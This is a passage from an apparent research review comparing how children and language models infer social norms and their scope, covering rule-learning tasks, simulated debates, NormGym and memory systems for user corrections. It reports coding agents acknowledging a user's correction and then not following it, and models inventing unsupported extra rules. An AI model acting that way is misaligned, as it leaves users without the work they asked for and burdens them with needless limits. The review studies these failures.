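GPT-4's descriptions of its rules are more informative about scope. Its labels agreed with its stated rule about 96% of the time, so the descriptions seem to reflect what it was doing. Its final description was equivalent to the true rule in 44% of cases when the rule depended only on an object's own features, and in none when the rule depended on the other objects. When the rule was "the only blue circle in the set", GPT-4 settled on "small blue circle". This fitted 98% of the examples it had seen but would wrongly exclude a large blue circle that was the only blue circle in its set.

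Many norms are relational in the same way. An office might expect people to copy the greeting the client used, or to let the most senior person in a thread reply first. An assistant that used only features of the message might learn to write "Dear" to Ms Ortiz, and would then use the wrong greeting if she switched to "Hi".

### Generalising from one example

These experiments gave learners dozens of examples, whereas children in the protest studies often had only one. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the number game to test learning from fewer examples. The learner sees one to four numbers that belong to a hidden concept and decides which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it.

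When people saw 15 as the only example of a concept, they extended the concept to nearby numbers and to multiples of five. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted 15 and nothing else. It began to generalise with two or three examples, and with four, its answers matched a Bayesian learner's about as closely as people's did.

Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of the Bayesian learner to see which version behaved most like o1-mini. The best match had no prior and chose the concept with the highest likelihood, which for a single example is the example itself. This version fit people's answers worst.

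All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released up to April 2026, using 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning, including moral judgment. In the text experiments, the best model explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while a reference based on comparing people with each other reached 93%. Newer and larger models did better, but they improved much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and coding. The questions often had no correct answer, so a model that differed from people wasn't necessarily reasoning badly.

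### No shared test of norm learning

No published study appears to have given children and language models the same norm-learning task. The largest direct comparison with children is *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), by Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, which covers 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Its six tasks test mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, mental rotation, visual patterns and reasoning about other people's beliefs and emotions, but none tests the ability to infer a norm. On several tasks, smaller models made errors more like those of less able children, who were often younger.

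It is tempting to fill this gap with results from other kinds of rule, but each differs from a norm in ways that affect scope:

- **Grammar.** Whether a noun takes "-ka" depends on the noun. Whether "Hi" is acceptable may depend on who is writing, to whom, and what happened last week. The plural experiment shows how a learner handles exceptions, but not how it decides which features of a situation matter.
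- **Logic.** Participants in the "wudsy" experiment knew that only size, colour and shape could matter, and they eventually learned the right answer for every object. A supervisor's strike-out comes with no list of relevant features and no verdict on the other messages.
- **Cause and effect.** If someone presses the wrong button, the machine doesn't start. If someone breaks a norm, the email still arrives. Children treat these cases differently even when the actions are identical, as the over-imitation experiments found, so a model that is good at working out how a machine works may still be poor at noticing what people object to.

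Failure on one test doesn't reliably predict failure on another either. A model that fails to generalise from the number 15 might generalise readily from "Hi Sam!", because it has much stronger expectations about offices than about arbitrary sets of numbers.

The island experiment by Partington and colleagues would be a good basis for a shared test, because it measures scope directly and children have already done it. Researchers would need to replace the Hibbles, the Glerks and their ribbons, since the paper may be in a model's training data.

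### What makes the comparison uneven

Even if children and models took the same test, one difference is that models usually get a written description of what people saw. In the plural experiment, people matched sentences to pictures, while models read short stories in English with the invented nouns inserted. In the junk experiment, a child had to notice from a stranger's manner whether an action was deliberate. A written version would have to say "on purpose" or "by accident", which would tell the model much of what the child had to infer.

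*CogGym* includes pictures and videos, but models did worst on the videos, where the best model explained only 43% of the variation in people's answers. Its format also cannot include tasks in which each step depends on the participant's previous response, as happens when someone corrects a learner. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that children also learn language this way, with immediate feedback from people around them, whereas models typically learn from text that nobody wrote in response to them.

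Test material may also be in the training data. Wu and colleagues checked for this by showing models the materials of published experiments and asking for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175. However, its answers were not significantly closer to people's when its guess at the title was more accurate, which suggests that recognition didn't explain much of its performance. The check doesn't rule out an effect of training data, because a model could have learned a well-known finding without being able to name the paper.

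Wu and colleagues found that a model's answers vary little from run to run, so repeated runs of one model are not like a group of different people, either. The 15 runs per condition in the plural experiment are therefore evidence about two particular models, not about models in general.

Models and people differ most in prior exposure. Language models train on tens of trillions of words, and *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) puts the gap between them and people at a factor of about a million. A model that infers the right norm from one correction may be drawing on thousands of similar corrections in its training text. This matters a great deal for judging whether models learn as children do, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a useful office assistant.

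Researchers could reduce the problem by controlling a model's training data. *Learning to Learn a Language* describes a model trained only on artificial sequences that could then learn to predict natural language from the text in its context. A similar model trained on nothing about manners, offices or rules would be a fairer match for a three-year-old, though it would also lack much that a three-year-old knows about people.

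## Experiments in which models must discover a hidden norm

Some researchers invent a norm that no real group has ever had, such as a rule that everyone must write "drendal" in place of "and". A group of simulated agents enforces the rule, and the researchers check whether a newcomer works it out. This avoids the expense of retraining a model without any text about manners.

### Why the norms are arbitrary

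Testing a model with an arbitrary norm shows whether it is learning the norm or recalling it from training. No business email guide in the model's training data recommends "drendal", so a newcomer that follows the rule must have learned it from the group.

Real groups have arbitrary norms too, and Li and colleagues point out that people enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent real harm.

But an invented norm has no purpose, and a norm's purpose often shows people which cases it covers. Someone who knows that an office is formal with clients to look professional can sensibly guess whether to be formal with a former client, but nobody can reason that way about "drendal". These experiments are therefore better at testing whether a model can find a rule than whether it can judge the rule's scope.

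### A debate that shuts the newcomer out

Wynn and colleagues added a newcomer to a pair of established agents who discussed difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The newcomer ran on Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and the other two ran on GPT-5 Nano. The established agents knew the group's norm and always followed it.

There were 48 possible norms. Some, such as including a check mark, ending with a farewell or using the word "true" exactly twice, came from an existing test of how well models follow instructions. Others used made-up words, such as requiring a message to begin with "gramblix".

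The group worked through 50 questions, each in the same way:

1. All three agents write an initial answer with their reasoning.
2. In the discussion rounds that follow, the newcomer either watches the others or takes part. It mostly watches during the early questions and mostly takes part in the later ones.
3. When the newcomer takes part and its last message followed the norm, the others share their reasoning. If the message broke the norm, they reply "No response."

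The newcomer benefits from learning the norm because it answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. But the sanction doesn't show which part of the message was wrong, or even that the message was the problem.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, and it largely failed to follow the norms, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, played the role. However, its instructions never mentioned a norm and told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage, so it might have responded to silence by trying to be friendlier.

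Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit shows a model some past conversations and asks it to make the new message consistent with them. It never writes down a rule.
- Infer + Edit first has the model describe the norm in a sentence or two, and then edits the message to fit that description.
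- Contrastive does the same, but compares messages that followed the norm with messages from the newcomer that drew a sanction.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what the newcomer believes the norm is and what each of the others seems to believe, and revises its description after every debate.

All four did better than memory alone, but none was reliable. Direct Edit was the strongest, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit followed it 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three models tested, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Putting the norm into words adds a step where a weaker model can make a mistake, which then affects every message it edits.

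The type of norm mattered too. Modules followed norms that only required adding a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. Some differences had no obvious explanation. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed the norm of opening with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the norm of opening with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

It is unclear how much of the modules' advantage came from better inference, because their instructions also said that there was a norm or pattern to look for, and the memory-only newcomer was not given this hint. Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, found that such a hint can make a large difference. They gave models group chats in which other people followed an unstated norm two or three times, and asked for the next message. The table shows how often the model's message followed the norm, with and without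 a sentence saying that the chat might contain a repeated local pattern or norm.

| Model | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

The hint didn't reveal the norm, so Gemini and Fable must have been able to find the pattern in many chats where they had ignored it. Much of the difficulty for these models was realising that other people's behaviour should affect their own.

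### Copying quirks along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues also gave the established agents quirks, habits that the group doesn't enforce. In their illustration, the norm is to include a smiley face, but one agent also writes in lower case and another uses exclamation marks everywhere. A newcomer with normative competence should copy only the smiley face.

Instead, the newcomers over-imitated. The module-model combinations that followed the norm most often also copied the most quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take into account who enforces what, copied quirks somewhat less than the other two modules.

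The modules' written descriptions show the same confusion. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and two of the quirks were a star and the made-up word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module's description said that every message needed all three, along with the word "side". It also included invented uses for the symbols, with lightning bolts for paragraphs and stars for secondary points. In another case, where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module's description mentioned only "velmish".

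A newcomer that copies everything can't easily discover its mistake. If its messages contain both the lightning bolt and the star, the others will reply regardless of which symbol the norm requires. The newcomer would have to leave out the star once to see whether the others still replied. An assistant that has become formal with everyone has the same problem.

The newcomer could also have noticed that one established agent never used the star and still took part. But the Theory of Mind module received the others' replies pooled together without names, which made that difference harder to see. Direct Edit's instructions were to match the patterns in past conversations, so copying quirks was consistent with them. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether the underlying model could have separated the norm from the quirks if asked.

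Wynn and colleagues next limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for each letter of the alphabet. Copying these quirks left less room for anything else. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. A selective learner would have skipped the sonnet and used its words for the norm and the exam question.

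Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three models. The combinations that had copied the most quirks earlier dropped the most, which suggests they were still copying and running out of room. Preschoolers were more selective in the experiment where copying a useless step destroyed someone's property.

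Some of these demanding quirks, however, looked like good ways to answer an exam question, such as setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps or using a bulleted list. A model might adopt these because they seem helpful, without recognizing them as norms. The sonnet is a cleaner test because it doesn't improve the answer.

Models may also copy text simply because it is in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six very small models that use software tools by writing commands. After a command failed and the error message was added to the context, the models became more likely to write the same command again. When they had four commands to choose from, the probability of writing the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command's text, regardless of the message that followed.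 Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed about three-quarters of the effect, while telling the model not to repeat itself didn't help.

If larger models have a weaker version of this tendency, quirks could spread through a debate without any model inferring a norm, and a sanctioned message could make its own repetition more likely. But this is only a possible explanation, because the largest model Gumaan tested had 1.7 billion weights, less than half as many as the newcomer in the debates.

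### A café with an unwritten rule

In NormGym, the newcomer moves around a simulated place instead of writing messages. Li and colleagues built ten such places, including a café, a bank and a library. Each is a grid shared by six to ten agents, whose orange, green or blue shirts mark their social groups. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving.

One of 50 norms applies to everyone. The norms fall into four families.

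| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must follow a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

Breaking the norm is physically possible, but the offender then loses 20 points and displays a red X for one step. Each goal is worth only 10 points, so breaking the norm to finish sooner is never worthwhile.

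The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, the model receives a picture and a written description, chooses a move and states its best guess at the norm. At least one other agent doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can see somebody else break it.

The test then uses the model's final guess, which it can no longer revise. The model plays three episodes in the café with new starting points and goals, and three in a place it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues arranged every episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

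| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from failing to discover the norm. The leading models' scores dropped only slightly in new places, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a route through the café.

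The two best models had different weaknesses. In the café, Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of episodes with queueing norms, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With allocation norms, GPT-5.6 Sol did better, succeeding in 48.5% of episodes compared with 30.3% for Opus 5.

The human figure is based on only the best result for each norm. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, who each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. They wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, not measure how well a typical person does.

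Keeping the best of four attempts can raise a score a great deal. If each person had a 41% chance of solving a norm, independently of the others, the chance that all four would fail is 0.59^4, or about 12%, so at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The published human result is therefore compatible with an average person doing no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, or doing much better.

The success rate also misses some overgeneralisation. For example, if the norm forbids only the left door, a newcomer that believes everyone must use the bottom door will never break it. The models' final guesses contained many extra rules. Li and colleagues split Opus 5's guesses into separate rules and found that 43% were neither stated nor implied by the real norm, while another 29% only repeated the task's instructions. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described how to queue but added a compulsory exit route and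 several forbidden areas. An office assistant with such beliefs might rarely offend anyone but still make its work needlessly awkward.

### Whose sanctions models learn from

Li and colleagues used another model to grade how closely each model's guess matched the real norm after every step. The stronger models improved quickly over the first 50 steps but little after that, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

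The models' guesses about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must stay more than six squares away from anyone in another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none received a red X. The model still kept its guess until it received a sanction itself.

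Sanctions in NormGym are automatic, so any move that doesn't get a red X is permitted. One unpunished move by the others should have been enough to show this kind of move was allowed, but GPT-5.6 Sol treated their unpunished moves more as if no one had checked them.

The way NormGym presents evidence may explain part of this pattern. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the model gets a written notice, and the violation stays in its memory. When another agent breaks the norm, the only sign is the red X in that step's picture. The model's memory covers the last ten steps and records where the others were, but not whether they were sanctioned. The newcomer's own violations were therefore easier for the model to notice and remember. Researchers could measure how much this matters by describing everyone's sanctions in the same words and keeping them in memory for the same number of steps.

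Forgetting can't fully explain the 173 ignored moves, though. They came at about three per step, so the last ten steps alone would typically have contained around 30.

Models also seem to have difficulty learning from others when no norms are involved. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) adapted a research tournament that compares learning alone with learning from others. A simple algorithm earned more when it could observe its peers, so the peers' behaviour contained useful information. Three mid-sized language models did not benefit from observing peers. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, earned about half as much reward per unit of text it processed when it could watch others as when it worked alone.

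Most people in NormGym, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. People can be wrong about how they learned something, but these reports fit the findings of *From imitation to implementation*, in which two- and three-year-olds learned as much from seeing another person corrected as from being corrected themselves.

An office assistant that learned only from being sanctioned itself would have to offend somebody to learn each norm. It could read a thread in which a supervisor corrects a colleague's greeting and still use the same greeting the next day.

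Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing skill. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The most successful training had the model practice both choosing a permitted move and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. The model became much better at both, and its accuracy in judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%. But its success rate in the full test rose only from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes).

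After training, the model still barely revised its guesses when it watched others. It could judge another agent's move when asked, but didn't use that ability when it had to discover a norm. The experiment used one small model and trained it on each family separately, so it saw between seven and eleven norms at a time. A larger model trained on thousands of varied norms might learn a more general skill.

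### Do models copy indiscriminately?

Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate behaviour without working out whether anyone enforces it. Li and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

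The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Debates with quirks | NormGym with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Model inferring the norm | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who has the irrelevant behaviour | Individual agents | All the other agents |
| Sanction | "No response." to a whole message | A red X after a single move |
| Sanctions on others | None, since the others always comply | Visible to the newcomer |
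| Norms | Include ones that modules often failed to learn | Eight that the model had already solved |
| What the researchers counted | How often the newcomer copied a quirk | Whether it still succeeded without a violation |

How the researchers measured success makes the biggest difference. In NormGym, a newcomer could pause after every move and still get a perfect score if it reached its goals without a violation. By the same standard, the debate newcomer that used both a lightning bolt and a star would have passed, because it followed the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol might have copied the pauses in some episodes without affecting its success rate. The habit of using one door was difficult to copy because it appeared with procedure norms, where the newcomer's task already specified a door.

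The choice of norms also made it easier for GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed, because a model has the least reason to latch on to something irrelevant when it already finds the norm easily. Even so, the habit lowered its score on two norms, each of which forbade one door. On one of these, the model took the other agents' pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way. Nobody has reported results for the many norms it hadn't solved, where a distracting habit would probably do more harm.

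NormGym's test was harder in one respect, because a habit that everybody shares looks more like a norm than one agent's preference for stars does. GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted the shared habit most of the time. A red X on a single move also narrows down the cause much better than silence after a 200-word message.

The results are therefore compatible. The debates are good evidence that some small and mid-sized models copy far too much in these modules. They don't justify the same conclusion about the strongest models, but the unsupported rules in Opus 5's guesses suggest that strong models also read too much into what they see, even when it doesn't make them fail.

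A direct comparison would involve putting GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 into the debates, labeling who wrote each message, and counting the quirks. Both benchmarks appeared in late 2026, and neither this experiment nor a rerun of either benchmark with newer models seems to be public yet.

### Chats with more familiar norms

Two other experiments used norms that a real group might have. A model may already behave as such a norm requires, so these experiments must handle the problem of memory differently.

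Winiarek and colleagues removed any chat in which a model followed the norm without seeing it demonstrated. This left 38 chats, 22 of them set in workplaces. In one group, people answer yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". In another, they push back on sudden requests. A typical polite reply breaks these norms, so a model can succeed only by adapting to the group.

These chats contain no sanctions, so nothing in them shows whether the group enforces the pattern or just happens to talk that way. The final message always calls for the behaviour the others have demonstrated, so a model that copied every pattern it saw would do very well here and badly in the debates with quirks. Winiarek and colleagues found that models could get nearly perfect scores when told to find similar earlier messages and imitate the replies. A high score shows that a model can adapt to a group, but not that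 it can tell a norm from a habit.

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed six models as newcomers in simulated group chats, where the other members, also run by a language model, sanctioned them for breaking a hidden norm. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down, apologised or changed its style after 84.3% of sanctions, while the weakest model, Mistral Medium 3.1, did so after 57.6%. Across the models, the rate was 80.4% after direct objections but 61.4% after mocking parody. A model can apologise without knowing which norm it broke, so these rates show how often models noticed disapproval but not whether they understood it.

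Jacniacki and Bilski also found signs that two models learned by watching. The more often Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen others follow the norm before first breaking it, the less often they broke it afterwards. The correlations for these two models were moderate, at −0.33 and −0.24 respectively, while those for the other four were close to zero. This result seems more encouraging than NormGym's, perhaps because models learn more easily from written chat than from marks in a picture. But the researchers didn't control how many demonstrations came before the first mistake. A norm that is easy to follow would delay the first mistake and make later ones rarer, which could produce the same correlation without any learning.

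The most relevant result for the office assistant is that models complied 99.3% of the time when the hidden norm called for informal address, but only 64.3% of the time when it called for formal address. All six models had this bias. An assistant that opens with "Hi Sam!" may therefore need more evidence to learn that an office is formal than to learn that it is casual. Experiments with "drendal" can't reveal such a bias, because models have no existing habit to overcome.

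### What simulated groups leave out

In the debates and in NormGym, every violation brings an immediate sanction, whoever commits it. Enforcement in a real organisation is far less dependable. A supervisor may overlook a greeting on a busy day, complain about it a week later, or tolerate it from a senior colleague. One unpunished "Hi" wouldn't rule out a norm there. A learner that abandoned its guess after a single counterexample would often be wrong, so the caution that looks like a failure in NormGym could sometimes be sensible at work.

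The simulated groups also enforce one norm at a time, and it never changes. An office has many norms, and they can conflict, as when a client expects a reply within minutes but company policy requires a manager to approve it first. A newcomer who is sanctioned there has to work out which norm was broken before working out which situations that norm covers.

Learners in these experiments also get a lot of evidence. A NormGym newcomer has 200 steps to learn from, and a debate newcomer has 50 questions with several rounds each. An assistant at work may get far fewer corrections, since a supervisor who keeps striking out the same greeting may stop using it before the fifth time. But the NormGym newcomer can only move or wait, so it can't ask about a norm the way a new employee can ask a colleague how people address clients.

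The experiments only partly test whether a model learns where and to whom a norm applies. Some NormGym norms apply differently to different shirt colours, and the new places test whether a model can apply a norm in another setting. But the model is told that it is still dealing with the same group, so the norm always carries over. No episode puts it among people who have never heard of the café's rule, where following the rule would be a mistake, although an assistant faces that situation when it moves from one firm to another.

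## Experiments on corrections that models keep in memory

In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) stored users' comments on a model's faulty plans and reused them on similar plans. This made the model up to seven percentage points better at avoiding past mistakes in new cases. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a model infer the preferences behind a user's edits and apply them to later drafts. GPT-4 simulated the user.

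The office assistant needs something similar. By next week, the session in which the supervisor struck out "Hi Sam!" will be over, and the assistant will have only a stored note. It may repeat the mistake despite the note, or apply the note to messages the correction wasn't about. Many experiments measure only one of these errors, so a system can score very well on one benchmark and poorly on another.

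### Having a correction and following it

Zhou and colleagues built a test from about two months of one person's real daily sessions with coding agents. In 142 cases, the user corrected an agent. In one, the user complained that the agent had left debug files behind again and said it should clean them up before stopping. The researchers turned 19 of these cases into new tasks, with 29 checks on whether an agent followed the user's preferences. The tasks didn't mention the preferences, but the other 123 cases provided evidence of them.

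Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

| What the agent had to go on | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

The agents passed nearly a third of the checks with no help, presumably because some of the user's preferences matched their usual behaviour. Giving them every rule closed only about a third of the remaining gap. They did no better when they received only the relevant rules, so the right rule wasn't simply getting lost among the others. Often an agent acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in its plan, and then finished the task without following it. In other cases it treated the rule as less important than finishing the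 code.

The explicit conditions attached to those rules may have caused the rise to 70.1%, but so may the checker that compared the agent's work with the rules. The test's checks also reflect only one user's habits. A more basic limitation is that every check concerned a case where the preference applied, so an agent that followed every rule everywhere would have scored 100%. The test can therefore detect undergeneralisation but not overgeneralisation.

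### How a correction becomes a rule with limits

The best-performing rules came from TellOnce, which Zhou and colleagues built. A model first decides whether a user's message contains a correction worth keeping. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary limit, so the system doesn't store it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project, even if the user says it only once. Similarly, "from now on, be more detailed" changes a stored preference for short answers, but "be detailed this time" doesn't.

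The system then works out what the user rejected and what is still acceptable. It may read earlier messages to learn what a word like "that" refers to, but every requirement in the resulting rule must be based on the user's own words. It compares this rule with the ones it already has, and reuses, revises or replaces one of them or adds a new one. An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies.

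Next, the system tries to prepare a check. A short program can enforce a word limit, but most rules need a model to judge whether the agent has complied. Before using a check, the system writes three to nine test cases in which someone follows the rule, breaks it or does something the rule doesn't cover. In a separate step, a model labels these cases without seeing the intended answers. The system uses the check only if the labels match those answers and the check then gives the right results. Because some cases must fall outside the rule, the system has to decide in advance where the rule stops applying. If no check passes, a clear rule still serves as guidance.

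Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a user who says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." Later, an agent edits a file containing a comment that explains that the program retries once because an old proxy closes idle connections. If the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, the check fails and the system can prompt a revision. If the agent rewords the explanation, the check passes. The rule doesn't apply in other projects. If the system has no record of the old comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

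All this depends on the user saying something. When a supervisor strikes out "Hi Sam!" without comment, the system has no words to base a rule on.

### Testing the rules on later tasks

Zhou and colleagues next tested whole memory systems on two existing benchmarks. ClawArena has long multi-step tasks in a workspace of files, and the part of MemoryArena they used involves planning group trips. A model simulated three users, each with a private list of preferences, conditions and exceptions. These users corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the agent's memory and gave the agent new tasks without further corrections.

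The table shows the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference that applied. PGMem is another memory system. "Rules as text" means the agent saw TellOnce's relevant rules but no checker was running.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | Rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
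| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Trip planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Trip planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Trip planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

In trip planning, a clearly written rule was nearly enough, and checking lowered the violation rate by at most another 2.7 points. In ClawArena, checking lowered it by a further 15 to 16 points for every model, but even with checking, Haiku violated a preference on more than two-thirds of the questions. The agents completed the tasks about as well as they did with other memory systems.

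The same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, checked the agents' work and graded the results, which is a reason for caution. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of violation, it will do so both as checker and as grader, which would make the full system look better than it is. This is less of a concern for the figures for rules as text, because no checker was involved. Like the 29 checks, this measure also doesn't count cases where an agent applied a preference in a situation it wasn't meant for.

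### Failing to infer a rule and failing to follow one

An agent that repeats a corrected mistake may never have inferred the rule, or it may have the rule but not apply it. These failures need different remedies, since more examples won't help an agent that already has the right rule.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the main problem is getting agents to follow rules. In a separate test, they gave TellOnce's rule extractor 192 instructions. For 175 of them, it correctly decided whether the instruction should last, where it applied and what should trigger it. It also rejected all 48 instructions meant for one task only. Agents in the coding test followed rules only about half the time, even with the correct rules in view. However, most of the 192 instructions stated their scope, so the extraction test shows that a model can read a rule's scope from a sentence, which is much easier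 than inferring it from a correction that doesn't state it.

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the harder kind of inference with the MemPABench benchmark. Its four simulated users have the personalities of characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and places changed so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of the shows. Each user has 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how much detail it gives and whether it asks before acting. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life, which sometimes differ.

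The assistant works with each user for 99 sessions spread over four simulated months. The users never name the settings they want, and only react to what the assistant does. Five of the sessions contain an event that changes a preference, such as a bad outcome that makes the user more cautious. The assistant then has to choose a setting explicitly in new situations.

The table gives averages over GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The middle column covers only preferences that differ between work and personal life, and the last column covers only preferences that changed.

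| Memory | Right setting | Right both at work and in personal life | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| One file of notes, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

After 99 sessions, three of the four memory systems were hardly better than guessing, which would find the right setting 45.2% of the time. The models almost always chose the right setting when the researchers told them what it was. The main problem in this experiment was therefore learning the preference from the user's reactions and recalling it when making the decision.

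The systems failed to retrieve much of the stored information. Three of them search for stored material that resembles the user's current message, and complaints about an assistant's manner rarely resemble the next task. In a sample of 334 decisions with these systems, the model's input contained an applicable preference only seven times. In one case, a user had objected when the assistant sent a reminder without being asked. When a similar decision came up, the search over past messages found the old reminder but not the stored objection.

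Differences in test design may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the coding test, in which agents often ignored rules they had been given. MemPABench gave the model one preference, with a definition, and required it to state its choice at the point where the preference mattered. The coding agents received their rules at the start of a long task and had to recall them later without a reminder.

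Even in MemPABench, models that chose the right setting didn't always act on it. For five settings, including terse replies and hidden reasoning, only 60% of replies after a correct choice met the researchers' standard, compared with 95% for the other settings. One model chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

*Know It, Act on It* (2026) found a similar gap across 16 systems and 1,000 preferences of invented users. The systems could often recall a preference when asked but acted on it poorly. They failed to understand a preference more often than they failed to retrieve or apply it. A system can therefore fail to follow a stored correction for several reasons, and how common each reason is varies with the test.

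### Preferences that spill into other situations

The file of notes was the best memory in MemPABench at finding the right setting and at keeping up with changes. But on preferences that differed between work and personal life, it did worse than no memory. It got both settings right in 14.4% of cases, while random guessing would get both right in roughly 20%. In 26.9% of cases, the model applied the work setting to personal life or the reverse. Only 18 preferences differed in this way, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

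In one example, a user in a personal session asked the assistant to work on one task at a time, and the system recorded this in the file under a general heading. When the user later corrected the assistant at work, the system recorded the correction only as an exception for closely related sub-items. In a later decision about work, three of the four models chose to take one task at a time in every run, although the user wanted something else there.

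The user's reactions had shown when the preferences applied, but the notes left this out, as a note saying only "use formal greetings" would. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that deployed assistants often insert memories into the context as a flat list of facts and preferences. Unless each entry states when it applies, a model reading the list has little way to tell a preference for every occasion from one for family messages.

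Models also misjudge scope when the memory is accurate. In PairPref, Lu and colleagues gave eight models the relevant preference directly, so retrieval couldn't fail. Each of the 1,227 test items has two situations with the same preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. The model chooses among four replies in one version of the test and writes its own in the other.

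When the models chose from given replies, Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing the right kind of reply in both situations for 66.4% of the pairs. Grok 4.6 did worst, at 23.6%. When the models wrote their own answers, their success rates ranged from 3.6% to 18.3%. Most often, they used the preference in both situations, doing so in 71% to 92% of pairs.

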